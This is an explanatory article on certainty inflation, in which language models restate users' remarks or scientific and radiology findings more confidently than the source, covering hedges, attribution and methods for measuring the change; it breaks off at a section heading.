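# Certainty inflation when language models paraphrase or summarize what users said

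## What is certainty inflation?

Certainty inflation happens when a language model restates a claim in wording that sounds more certain than the original. People use language models, the software behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize articles, tidy up emails, write up appointments and keep notes on earlier conversations. Each task produces a restatement, meaning any text that conveys what a source said. A restatement can get the topic, people and events right and still misreport how sure the source was.

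The reverse, certainty deflation, happens when a restatement sounds less sure than its source. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call a change in either direction certainty distortion. In their tests on scientific findings and radiology reports, most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

### One message, six restatements

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I think the new pills might be giving my dad headaches. He had two last week." A careful restatement would be "You think the new pills might be giving your dad headaches, and he had two last week." Each version below differs from that restatement in one place.

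| What changes | Restatement |
|---|---|
| The hedge "might" disappears | You think the new pills are giving your dad headaches. He had two last week. |
| The attribution to the user disappears | The new pills might be giving your dad headaches. He had two last week. |
| A guess about cause becomes a stated cause | You think the new pills might be giving your dad headaches. They gave him two last week. |
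| Two headaches become a habit | You think the new pills might be giving your dad headaches. He gets two a week. |
| One man becomes patients in general | You think the new pills might give patients headaches. Your dad had two last week. |
| A plain observation becomes doubtful | You think the new pills might be giving your dad headaches. He may have had two last week. |

Removing "might" makes the user sound sure of the cause, though it is still presented as only their opinion. Removing "you think" keeps the doubt but hides whose it was, so someone reading the sentence in a file could take it for a pharmacist's remark.

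The error in "They gave him two last week" is harder to spot. In the second sentence, the user only counted the two headaches, and the restatement adds a cause. It keeps both hedges from the first sentence, so a check for missing hedges alone would pass it. "He gets two a week" turns one week into a rate, though the pills are new and there may have been only one week to observe. The version about patients makes a claim about people the user never mentioned.

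The last version unhelpfully weakens the report of the two headaches. They were the only thing in the message that anyone had observed, and the user reported them without hedging.

Restatements often make several of these changes at once. The note "Father gets headaches from new medication" makes the first four. Belem and colleagues give a real case from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist had described extra space behind the breastbone as possibly explained by chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, among other diagnoses. A small model, Qwen3 (8B), paraphrased the sentence and stated that the disease caused the space. Belem and colleagues point out that a clinician who relied on the paraphrase might move toward treating the disease too early.

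### Hedges and boosters

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the word "hedge" to the study of meaning, using it for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy" (Lakoff, 1973). His paper, *Hedges*, is more about category membership than doubt. People rank robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and chickens as better examples than penguins, so Lakoff gave membership a degree between zero and one and described how small phrases shift it. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or nearly true, but "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is fully a bird. Lakoff's list of hedges also includes "very", "really" and "literally", which make things less fuzzy.

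Linguists later gave the two directions separate names. *Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005), a study of 240 research articles from eight disciplines, describes hedges as devices such as "possible", "might" and "perhaps", which writers use to hold back full commitment to a claim. Boosters are words such as "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate", which writers use to express certainty. A restatement can inflate certainty by dropping a hedge or adding a booster. For example, "The new pills are clearly giving your dad headaches" drops the user's hedge and adds the booster "clearly".

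Linguists do not all count "I think" as a hedge. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) classes "about" and "somewhat" as approximators, which blur the content of a claim, and "I think" and "I believe" as plausibility shields, which lower the speaker's commitment to it. For tracking certainty, both belong with the hedges, because dropping either makes a claim sound firmer. The typology also includes factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. "You realized that the new pills are giving your dad headaches" presents the cause as settled even without "clearly" or "certainly", whereas "You believe that" would leave it open.

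Judging how much meaning is lost when a restatement drops a hedge depends partly on why the person hedged. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, explains that academic writers put "X may cause Y" where "X causes Y" would go beyond what they know. They also hedge to protect themselves if they turn out to be wrong, and to leave colleagues room to disagree. Someone who writes "I think we should perhaps start at three" may have no doubt about the time. Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to assign a single motive to a given hedge. This makes restatements hard to assess, because an edit that seems to remove only a polite phrase may also remove a real doubt.

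Whether a restatement inflates certainty depends on how it compares with its source. A confident sentence is not evidence of inflation by itself, because there is no normal amount of hedging that every text should have. In 56 research articles, Hyland counted an average of 14.6 hedges per thousand words, with 20 in marketing and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Articles had almost three times as many hedges as university textbooks in the same disciplines. Textbook authors can often drop a "may" with good reason, because the field has come to accept the claim since the first article appeared, but a model rewording a remark about one man's headaches has no such reason.

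### Reporting verbs and attribution

A reporting verb introduces someone else's claim. The University of Bristol's *Bristol English for Academic Purposes (BEAP) Grammar* contrasts "Research shows that poverty is increasing" with "Research suggests that poverty is increasing". The claim about poverty is worded identically in both, but only the first presents it as certain.

Teachers of academic English do not fully agree on how strong these verbs are. Bristol's table puts "show" with "prove" among the certain verbs, while the University of Warwick puts it with "describe" and "note" among the neutral ones. Changing "notes" to "shows" therefore inflates certainty according to Bristol's table but not according to Warwick's. Human writers also differ in which verbs they use. *Reporting Verbs in Chinese MA Theses in Linguistics vs. International Linguistics Journal Articles* (2026) compared 20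 student theses with 45 published articles. The students favoured a group of verbs that includes "show" and "demonstrate", while the published authors favoured one that includes "argue" and "suggest". The verbs are grouped by the kind of act they describe, so the finding is only a loose guide to certainty.

Attribution is wording that tells the reader whose claim it is or where it came from, such as "my doctor said" or "I read online". English lets speakers leave it out. Some languages do not. The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald, in a description of the *Oxford Handbook of Evidentiality*, takes as an example Tariana, an Arawak language of Brazil, in which the verb carries one of five markers of source. To tell someone that José is playing football, a Tariana speaker adds:

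- *-naka* after seeing the game;
- *-mahka* after hearing it without seeing it;
- *-nihka* on finding that José's boots and the ball are gone;
- *-sika* when it is Sunday, José is out, and he usually plays on Sundays;
- *-pidaka* when somebody else passed on the news.

A sentence without a marker is ungrammatical, and people consider a speaker who uses the wrong one incompetent. According to Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, linguists have described markers of this kind, called evidentials, in more than a quarter of the world's languages.

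English lets speakers leave out how they know something. In the headache message, "He had two last week" could mean that the user saw the father holding his head or heard him complain on the phone. Restating it as "Your dad reported two headaches last week" implies that the father told the user, which the user never said. A related error is upgrading a source, as when "I read somewhere" becomes "research shows".

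*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), a study of what survives when models compress stored notes, argues that because English makes it optional to mark the source of a claim, a program that shortens text can delete the marking and still leave a grammatical sentence. In a language that requires the marking, deleting it would make the sentence ungrammatical.

A claim's source is different from its certainty, though. Aikhenvald insists that evidentials have no direct connection with truth or reliability, and that people can lie by choosing the wrong one. The marker for reported information carries an overtone of doubt in Estonian, but not in Tariana or Quechua. In English, "my neighbour said" lowers most readers' confidence in a claim, while "my cardiologist said" raises it. Losing an attribution can therefore make a claim seem more or less certain, and either way the reader loses the means of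 judging it.

### How many, how often, under what conditions

Words for amount and frequency also limit a claim. The George Mason University Writing Center's *Hedges* lists "some", "many", "sometimes" and "usually" alongside "perhaps", "probably" and phrases such as "based on the limited data". Conditions limit a claim too. If the user had written that the father gets the headaches when he takes the pills without food, a restatement that left out the food would describe a different problem with a different remedy.

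Removing every such limit often leaves a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks" or "these pills give patients headaches". Griffith University's teaching page *Hedging and Boosting* contrasts "Students arrive late for Monday morning classes" with "Students tend to arrive late", and describes the first as a statement about all students. In everyday speech, though, people accept "birds fly" while knowing that penguins do not. A generic can therefore mislead in a restatement, because the writer may mean most cases while the reader may take it to mean all of them.

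A restatement overgeneralizes when its claim covers more people, times or conditions than the source's claim did. This can happen even when the hedges stay the same. "You think the new pills might give patients headaches" is as tentative as the original but far broader. Overgeneralization and certainty inflation often occur together, but someone who checks only how confident a sentence sounds will miss the overgeneralization.

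### Truth, calibration, hallucination and sycophancy

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about its claim, and it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose a user suspects that new pills are giving their dad headaches. The restatement "The new pills are giving your dad headaches" is inflated even if the pills are the cause, because the user only suspected it. A doctor who read it would assume that someone had checked. "You think the new pills might be giving your dad headaches" reports the suspicion faithfully, and would still do so if the pills turned out to be harmless.

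Calibration concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80 percent confidence, about eighty of them are right. Belem and colleagues treat this as separate from expressed certainty. The headache message shows why, because the restatement has to convey the user's confidence, not the model's. A model could be perfectly calibrated about drug side effects and still drop the user's "might". Even if it has excellent grounds for thinking that the pills do cause headaches, it should give them in a separate comment and not strengthen what the user wrote.

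Hallucination usually means content that a model makes up without support in its source or in fact. Dropping a "might" adds no invented person, date or event. But the two can overlap. "They gave him two last week" contains a causal claim that the user never made, and a strict checker could fairly call it a hallucination. Belem and colleagues began with single sentences partly because models add less unrelated material at that length, so a change in certainty is easier to see on its own.

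Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can produce certainty inflation. If a user already blames the pills, a sycophantic model may restate that suspicion more firmly. But if the user badly wants the pills to be harmless, the same tendency would lead the model to restate the suspicion more weakly. Models also inflate sentences from radiology reports, where there is no user's opinion to flatter. When an assistant replies "Yes, it's probably the pills", it gives its own opinion, which may be sycophantic or wrong but does not misreport the user.

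### How a model writes a restatement

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

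When a model paraphrases the headache message, it could write either "might be giving" or "are giving". The user's wording makes the first more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The cycle has no separate step to check whether the finished sentence is as certain as the original, though a model that reasons in writing before it answers may check this.

Post-training is the further training developers give a model after pretraining, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good results. It shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. For example, the model learns to treat "summarize this" as a request, where before it tended to continue the text. Belem and colleagues raise the possibility that post-training favours decisive wording over wording that faithfully conveys doubt, but their experiments did not test it.

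### Where assistants restate their users

Restatement is easy to overlook because users seldom ask for it by that name. It happens in at least six places:

- **Paraphrasing back in a reply.** "So the new pills are causing headaches" may open an answer about side effects. The user sees the sentence and can object, but may not bother, since the useful part comes after it.
- **Summarizing a conversation.** The user, a colleague or a support agent reads the summary in place of the exchange.
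- **Editing a draft.** Someone asks for a shorter or more professional email to the doctor, and the edited text goes out under that person's own name.
- **Writing up a meeting or a medical visit.** A remark made aloud becomes an entry in a record, which other people may act on without having heard it.
- **Writing to memory.** At a memory write, the assistant turns part of a conversation into a stored note for later use. The user may never look at the note.
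- **Compressing a long context.** When a conversation grows too long or too costly to process whole, software replaces the earlier part with something shorter.

The last two are meant to shorten text. Kwon notes that some memory systems extract standalone facts when they save a memory, while others collect observations and periodically condense them into broader ones. Some compression tools delete the tokens that contribute least to reconstructing an answer. Developers tune these systems for length, speed and successful retrieval, not for preserving how sure the speaker was, so the systems can treat a word like "might" as padding.

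One remark can also pass through several of these places. For example, the assistant paraphrases the headache message in its reply, saves a note based on the conversation, and a month later uses the note to draft a letter to the father's doctor. By then the model may have only the note to work from, and it can't recover a "might" that the note left out.

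## How can a change in certainty be measured?

A person can compare one restatement of the headache message with the original by eye, but comparing thousands requires a repeatable procedure. Researchers have tried four kinds.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | One text at a time | The hedges, attributions and similar cues in the text |
| Factual-consistency checks | The source and the restatement | Whether the source supports the restatement |
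| Trained certainty scorers | One text at a time | A score or grade for how certain the text sounds |
| Pairwise comparison | The source and the restatement together | Which of the two sounds more certain, and roughly by how much |

### Word lists

The simplest procedure uses a list of hedges to search the source and the restatement, and flags any hedges that the restatement drops. To build the list and measure how many hedges it misses, researchers need text in which people have marked the hedges by hand.

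In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) published a collection of this kind for biology and medicine. Two linguists independently marked each word that signals speculation or negation, along with its scope, the part of the sentence the word applies to. A chief linguist settled their disagreements. *Negated bio-events*, a later paper on negation in biomedical text, reports that the collection holds 11,871 sentences from abstracts, 6,383 from clinical reports and 2,670 from full articles.

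A measure of certainty has to account for which claim a hedge applies to, because a paraphrase can keep the hedge but move it to a different claim. For example, a user might write "The pills might be giving him headaches, and he had two last week," and a model might restate this as "The pills are giving him headaches, and he might have had two last week." Both sentences contain "might" once, so a program that only checked for the word would accept the second as faithful. But the second sentence turns the guess about the cause into a fact and casts doubt on whether he had two headaches last week.

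In 2010 the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) made hedges the subject of its shared task, a competition in which research teams run their programs on the same texts. The goal was to detect uncertainty cues and their scope, meaning the words each cue applies to (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010, *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*). Programs that extract facts from text need to separate facts from speculation, according to the organizers' web page (University of Szeged, *CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*). Of the 23 teams, 22 submitted results for biology papers and 16 for Wikipedia articles, but only 13 for the harder job of finding scope.

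These collections were meant for sorting facts from speculation within one text. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) reuses them to test a program that compares two texts. The program, also called FACTWASH, is a free tool that checks the notes an assistant stores about a conversation. For each sentence in a note, it finds the source sentence that shares the most content words. It then checks whether the note has lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a condition. If no source sentence matches, the tool reports the note as uncheckable rather than passing it.

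Kwon tested the underlying word lists on biomedical text, encyclopedia articles and political news. The collections contain 105,596 sentences in total, and Kwon scored the lists only on documents not used to build them.

| Cue | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

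Recall is the share of hand-marked cases that the hedge list flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. For every 100 hedged sentences, the list correctly flags 66 and wrongly flags about eight others. F1 combines recall and precision into one score that is high only when both are high.

The list for negation does well because English has a small, stable set of words for "not", which linguists call a closed class. Hedges and attributions form open classes, since speakers can always find another way to say that they are unsure or that somebody told them. Kwon tested this by searching half of the documents for missing terms. Kwon added a term to the list if it caught at least ten new sentences and human annotators had marked at least 60 percent of them. Only three negation terms qualified, and they raised recall from 0.88 to 0.94. The same search raised recall from 0.47 to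 0.66 for hedges and from 0.42 to 0.49 for attribution. The tool still misses many of both, including "overheard", "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is".

Kwon also wrote a set of hedged and attributed phrases that the lists lacked, then added forty terms by hand to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25 to 92 percent, but on a second set of similar phrases, written afterwards, it was 14 percent. Three more rounds of searching raised recall on the second set to 29 percent, from two of its fourteen phrases to four. One of the two added was "sources say", which the tool had missed because its list contained "says" and "said" but not "say".

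Even a complete list of explicit negation words, such as "not", will miss denials like "the pills fail to help" and "the pills lack any effect". Long lists also produce false positives, because many cue words have other uses. "Assuming" introduces a condition in "assuming he takes them with food" but not in "assuming command". Kwon improved the precision of the list for conditions from 0.55 to 0.61 by narrowing three such terms.

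A language model can recognize hedges that are missing from a word list. FACTWASH can send a model a single sentence and ask whether the sentence hedges and whether it attributes its claim to someone. The model must answer yes or no and quote the words that support a yes. If the quoted words are not in the sentence, the program discards the answer. Kwon compared this method with the word lists on 200 sentences for each kind of cue, half of which contained the cue. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, raised recall from 0.62 to 0.79 for hedges and from 0.45 to 0.60 for attribution, with little change in precision.

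Those gains concern single sentences. In the finished tool, the model can only withdraw flags the word lists raised, so it reduces false alarms without finding more lost hedges. When Kwon also let it raise flags on a set of real notes, it caught no more of the bad notes, and all three flags it added were wrong.

Models can identify hedges even more accurately in easier text. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had a small Gemini model pick out the hedges in other models' answers to questions. In 300 samples they checked by hand, it found every hedge, with a precision of 0.97. They had told the answering models to use at most one hedge per sentence, so the hedges were probably easier to spot than those in ordinary writing.

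Even a perfect hedge detector would not measure certainty, though. "The new pills are probably giving your dad headaches" still contains a hedge but makes a stronger claim than the user's "might". A sentence can also sound doubtful with no hedge at all. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which contains none of the words on their hedge list. When they compared the number of hedges in a scientific finding with people's ratings of its certainty, the correlation had a strength of only 0.55, where 1 would be perfect.

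### Factual-consistency checks

Researchers often use entailment to check whether an automatic summary is faithful to its article. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. A summary passes the check if the article entails every claim in the summary.

Checking whether the source entails the restatement should, in principle, catch certainty inflation. "The pills are giving him headaches" entails "The pills might be giving him headaches", but the reverse does not hold. A restatement that changes "might" to "are" should therefore fail the check.

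Certainty deflation would pass the same test. "He had two headaches last week" entails "He may have had two headaches last week", so checking only whether the source entails the restatement would miss the change. Checking both directions would help. The restatement is weaker if only the source entails the restatement, and stronger if only the restatement entails the source.

Even a flawless entailment test has two limitations. First, a restatement can fail for reasons other than certainty. "The pills might be giving him severe headaches" fails because it adds "severe", even though it keeps the hedge, so each failure has to be checked for its cause. Second, a restatement that drops "I think" fails in both directions, just as an unrelated sentence would. "The user thinks that the pills are giving him headaches" does not entail "The pills are giving him headaches", because the user could be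 wrong, and the reverse entailment fails because the pills could be the cause without the user suspecting it.

In practice the test is itself a trained model, which may or may not be sensitive to a small word like "might". Kwon states that factuality metrics score a claim as correct when it has lost only its hedge or its attribution. FACTWASH includes a comparison with the human labels that researchers use to judge these metrics, but no experiment in which a metric scores claims of this kind.

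The labels come from FRANK, a benchmark that Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2021. Annotators read machine-written summaries of news articles and sorted the errors by type, such as the wrong person, the wrong action, the wrong time or place, or material not in the article. Kwon ran FACTWASH on 4,800 of the sentences. It blocked 37.5 percent of those that all three annotators had judged free of errors. Some of these were false alarms, but Kwon also attributes the disagreement to different standards, since a news summary can leave out "according to the AP" but a stored note should keep the source of a rumour. If annotators accept missing attributions, a metric tuned to match their judgments will too.

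A second experiment by Kwon shows that a general question about accuracy can miss a change in certainty. Kwon gave language models 44 real memory notes along with their sources and asked whether each note would mislead a later reader. A human labeller had marked 20 of the notes as misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six of them and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten. The models explained passing a note by writing that it captured the "core fact" or preserved the key information.

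The word lists caught 19 of the 20, with about seven false alarms. That result probably overstates their accuracy, because Kwon had set one of the tool's thresholds using output from the same runs. On a separate set of deliberately unusual phrasings, the order reversed, and Haiku caught 24 of 26 bad notes while the word lists caught 15. Kwon tried only one wording of the question, and asking about certainty directly might have worked better.

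Measures of similarity in meaning can also miss a change in certainty. These convert each text into a long series of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how close the two series are. Belem and colleagues had models edit 400 scientific findings to sound more certain or less certain while changing as few words as possible. The typical similarity between an edited sentence and its original was close to 1, the maximum, whether the edit raised or lowered certainty. A high score is expected when the topic and facts are unchanged, so it is no evidence that the level of certainty stayed the same.

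### Trained certainty scorers

If hedges are only part of what makes a text sound certain, a program could learn the rest from human ratings. Pei and Jurgens collected such ratings for about 2,200 scientific findings, half from paper abstracts and half from news stories. Trained annotators rated how certain each finding sounded on a six-point scale. In a separate round they looked for six aspects of a finding that a writer can present as certain or uncertain:

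- **Number**, as in "approximately 250 individuals";
- **Extent**, as in "a moderate increase";
- **Probability**, as in "possibly associated with";
- **Framing**, or how the writers present their conclusion, as in "we suspect" against "we conclude";
- **Condition**, as in "if the medicine can be made shelf-stable";
- **Suggestion**, or what people should do next, as in "patients probably need more medicine".

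Some aspects affected the overall rating more than others. Doubt about probability or about a suggestion lowered it sharply, while doubt about a number or an extent lowered it only a little. Changing "about 250 people" to "250 people" therefore raises the sentence's overall certainty slightly, while changing "possibly associated" to "associated" raises it much more.

Pei and Jurgens then trained SciBERT, a small language model built for scientific text, to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 on average, and at 0.57 on a random sample of findings. Predictions from a simpler program that used only the frequency of each hedge had a correlation of about zero on the same test, largely because few of the findings contained a hedge.

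Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, applied a similar method to 800 pairs of texts, each made up of a finding from a paper and a news report or tweet about the same finding. Annotators graded each text separately as uncertain, somewhat uncertain, somewhat certain or certain. The two texts had different grades in 60 percent of the pairs.

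That figure partly reflects how hard certainty is to grade. Two annotators who graded the same texts agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44, so two equally certain sentences will sometimes get different grades. Wührl and colleagues combined several people's grades for each text, giving more weight to reliable annotators, which reduces this noise but does not remove it. Most of the changes were between neighbouring grades. When the researchers merged the four grades into two, 15 percent of the findings that were certain in the paper became uncertain in the report, and 13 percent of the uncertain ones became certain.

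The programs that Wührl and colleagues trained on these grades had F1 scores between 0.5 and 0.6 for certainty. That is good enough to reveal broad patterns in thousands of texts, but not to decide whether a particular restatement changed the certainty of the original.

Scorers are also less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues tested the Pei and Jurgens scorer on scientific findings, arguments, newspaper comments and Reddit posts in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024). Its average squared error was 0.83 on the scientific findings and between 1.56 and 2.31 on the other texts. They then trained larger models on 800 texts from all these sources. The best, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, had an error of about 0.9 even on a source left out of its training.

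Better coverage did not make scoring reliable for tentative text. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 467 people in the United States to rate how assertive explanations of political fact-checks sounded. Each explanation had a less assertive, an ordinary and a more assertive version. Across all three versions, the scores from their trained GPT-4o model correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, but among the less assertive versions alone, the correlation was 0.05. The model could identify those texts as tentative, but its scores barely tracked which ones people found more tentative. A tool for checking restatements of "I think it might be" would need to make that distinction.

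Near the top of the scale, scores have little room to rise when certainty increases. Belem and colleagues found this when they tested scorers on the edited findings. One original read "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis in SMA", where SMA is a muscle-wasting disease. The edited version replaced "suggested" with "strongly support". Most readers would notice the change, but the Pei and Jurgens scorer gave the original 0.997 out of 1 for framing the finding as certain and the edited version 0.999.

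This is partly because the scorer sorts sentences into classes, and the score is the probability that a sentence belongs in the class "certain". Once a sentence clearly belongs there, the probability is near 1, and making the sentence stronger cannot raise it much. A high score is therefore little help in judging how strong a sentence is compared with others in that class.

This weakness mainly affects increases in certainty. Belem and colleagues retrained the Wührl scorer, because the original was not public, and measured how much its score changed when they edited a sentence. On a possible range of −2 to +2, the median change was −1.03 for sentences edited to sound less certain and 0.04 for those edited to sound more certain. A study using this scorer would detect most weakening but miss much of the strengthening.

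Using a newer model did not fix the problem. When Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano to rate each sentence on its own from 0 to 1, it often gave an original and its edited version the same number, and the median difference was about zero. They attribute this to the model having no other sentence to compare with.

### Pairwise comparison

Showing both texts at once supplies the missing reference point. Belem and colleagues built their measure this way. They start from an ideal quantity c, the expressed certainty of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the change in a restatement as

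δ = c(restatement) − c(source)

A positive δ means inflation, a negative δ means deflation, and zero means that the restatement kept the source's certainty. Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of restatements with a nonzero δ. It is the sum of an upward part, the share with a positive δ, and a downward part, the share with a negative δ. The inflation-to-deflation ratio is the upward part divided by the downward part.

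Nobody can observe c directly, and the scorers' results show that estimates of it for single texts can be badly wrong. Belem and colleagues therefore estimate δ instead, using an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. Their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the source and the restatement as "Text A" and "Text B", with no sign of which is which. It writes out its reasoning about what makes each text sound certain or uncertain, then chooses one of five answers for which text presents its main finding more confidently: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B, or clearly B.

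Language models can favour an option because of its position, so the judge compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Belem and colleagues convert the two answers into a single score from −2 to +2. Suppose that the source is the headache message and the restatement is "You think the new pills are giving your dad headaches." The two answers could combine in these ways:

| Source first | Restatement first | Final score |
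|---|---|---|
| Restatement clearly more certain | Restatement clearly more certain | +2 |
| Restatement clearly more certain | Restatement slightly more certain | +1 |
| No clear difference | No clear difference | 0 |
| Restatement slightly more certain | Source slightly more certain | 0, recorded as inconsistent |

When the answers agree on the direction but not the strength, the weaker one counts. When they point in opposite directions, the pair counts as a tie. Both rules are cautious because they can only lower the reported distortion.

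Opposite answers occurred for 7 to 13 percent of paraphrases of scientific findings, depending on which model wrote them, and for 10 to 18 percent of rewrites in newspaper style. Belem and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.1, review these cases. It rated half of them as ties and gave contradictory answers on another third when they reversed the order. So the difference in certainty is probably very small or debatable in most of these pairs.

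### Does the judge agree with people?

Belem and colleagues selected 240 pairs of source and restatement and recruited people online to compare them on the same five-point scale. After nine people were excluded for inattention or careless answers, 129 annotators remained, all with a university degree. Each compared 20 pairs of scientific findings.

The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's α was about 0.25, on a scale where 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Pei and Jurgens had reached 0.67, but they gave their annotators an hour of training and several rounds of practice, and many of their findings differed obviously in certainty. The pairs in the later study were versions of the same sentence, so many of the differences were subtle.

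Because the annotators disagreed so much, no single person's answers can serve as the correct ones. Belem and colleagues instead compared each annotator's answers with the average of everyone else's. They used a rank correlation called Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two sets of answers put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The typical annotator's correlation with the average was 0.34, and the judge's was 0.47. The judge also did better than the retrained Wührl scorer, by about 0.16.

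The judge therefore predicts what a group of readers will think better than one member of the group does. This is useful, but 0.34 is a low baseline, and 0.47 leaves plenty of disagreement. The correlation also tests only the order of the pairs. A judge that rated every restatement one step more certain than people did would still put the pairs in roughly the same order, so its correlation with people would hardly change. But it would count many faithful restatements as inflated, and its figure for CD would be far too high. The correlation supports using the judge to find which restatements changed most, but it is much weaker evidence of how many changed.

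The choice of judge also raised a concern about bias towards its own writing, because GPT-5.4 mini was one of the models tested and had some of the lowest distortion rates. Belem and colleagues repeated the comparison with the retrained scorer, which has no connection to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini still had the lowest rate in its family, so the result probably isn't just due to that bias.

### How often does the judge see a difference that isn't there?

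A better way to test the count is to give the judge pairs whose answer is already known. While developing their method, Belem and colleagues made three sets of edited findings, one meant to be less certain than the source, one more certain, and one equally certain. They ran the judge on 100 pairs from each set.

| Intended certainty of the restatement | Judged more certain | Judged less certain | Tie | Inconsistent |
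|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the source | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| More than the source | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Equal to the source | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

The judge almost never missed a deliberate change and never got the direction wrong. But it reported a difference in 13 out of 100 pairs meant to be equal. Asking it to reason before answering had made it better at finding real changes but also more likely to report false ones. Without the reasoning, it reported a difference in only four of the equal pairs. Belem and colleagues read more than 60 of the inconsistent cases and found that the judge often acknowledged that a difference was minimal but reported it anyway. In some cases, the two versions differed only in active or passive voice, or in a swap such as "may serve" for "could function as".

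If the final judge behaves in the same way, it would give a set of perfectly faithful restatements a CD of about 13 percent. Nine of the false differences were increases in certainty and four were decreases. A split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if both directions were equally likely, so it is weak evidence that the judge is biased towards inflation. But it does show that a ratio of about 2 is not very reliable when it comes from only a few cases.

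The 13 percent figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, the judge in this test chose between three answers (Text A, Text B or a tie), while the final version has five, and Belem and colleagues do not report the same test for it. Second, some of the "equal" pairs may not have been equal. Models wrote the pairs, and when three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed far less on these than on the other two sets. Some of the 13 percent may therefore be small changes that the judge correctly detected.

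Most published rates for scientific text are well above this level. CD ranged from 38 to 64 percent across five models that paraphrased scientific findings, which is too high for false differences alone to explain. It was 12.5 percent for one model that simplified radiology sentences, which could be mostly noise.

The figures also depend on what counts as a change. In the newspaper-style rewrites, CD was between 44 and 75 percent when slight differences counted, but between 4 and 16 percent when only "clearly" more or less certain restatements counted. Replacing the judge with the retrained scorer lowered CD for the scientific paraphrases to between 25 and 36 percent. A distortion rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge and threshold produced it, and rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

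### Longer texts

The methods so far compare one sentence with another. A summary of a whole article may leave out some claims and merge others, and one important claim can become firmer while the overall tone stays the same. For longer texts, Belem and colleagues have the judge find the claims that appear in both versions, then compare the certainty of each. If a claim in the restatement has no counterpart in the source, the judge marks it as not applicable, so invented material isn't counted. For radiology reports, the judge matches sentences instead, because it is hard to say what counts as a separate claim.

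People often put their doubt in a separate sentence, and matching helps solve this problem too. Kwon gives the example "Alice has admin. Not sure though." A check that looked only at the first sentence would accept "Alice has admin" as a faithful note. FACTWASH therefore looks for hedges in the neighbouring sentences as well as the matching one. It looks for negations and attributions only in the matching sentence, because a "not" in the next sentence usually belongs to another claim.

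The version for longer texts has been tested less. Belem and colleagues checked it on 160 pairs of radiology sentences with known changes and found that it generally followed the intended direction. But they used those pairs to improve the judge's instructions, so the pairs are not an independent test. They have no similar set for academic abstracts, and they describe their results for whole documents as initial evidence.

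### A worked example

Suppose a model paraphrases 100 messages. The judge finds that 30 paraphrases sound more certain than their sources, 15 sound less certain and 55 show no clear difference. The developers then add an instruction to preserve certainty and run the same messages again. This time 22 paraphrases sound more certain, 22 sound less certain and 56 show no clear difference.

| | More certain | Less certain | CD | Inflation-to-deflation ratio |
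|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 30 | 15 | 45% | 2 |
| After the instruction | 22 | 22 | 44% | 1 |

The ratio has fallen from 2 to 1, so the model is no longer biased towards inflation. But CD has hardly changed, so someone who receives one of these paraphrases is still almost as likely as before to get a message with altered certainty. Both measures are needed to judge the instruction, because the ratio alone would suggest that it had worked completely and CD alone that it was useless.

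False differences change this ratio only a little. If the judge makes errors at the same rates as in the controlled test, about 60 of the first 100 paraphrases are really unchanged, and the judge wrongly calls about five of them more certain and two less certain. It also misses a few real increases. The 30 measured increases and 15 measured decreases would then correspond to about 27 real increases and 13 real decreases, so the ratio would still be roughly 2. But with only 3 increases and 1 decrease, a single error could lower the ratio from 3 to 1.

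An average score would obscure even more than the ratio does. If the 30 strengthened paraphrases each moved up one point and the 15 weakened ones each moved down two, the average change would be zero, the same as for a model that preserved every "might" and "I think".

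## Do models strengthen claims when they paraphrase or rewrite them?

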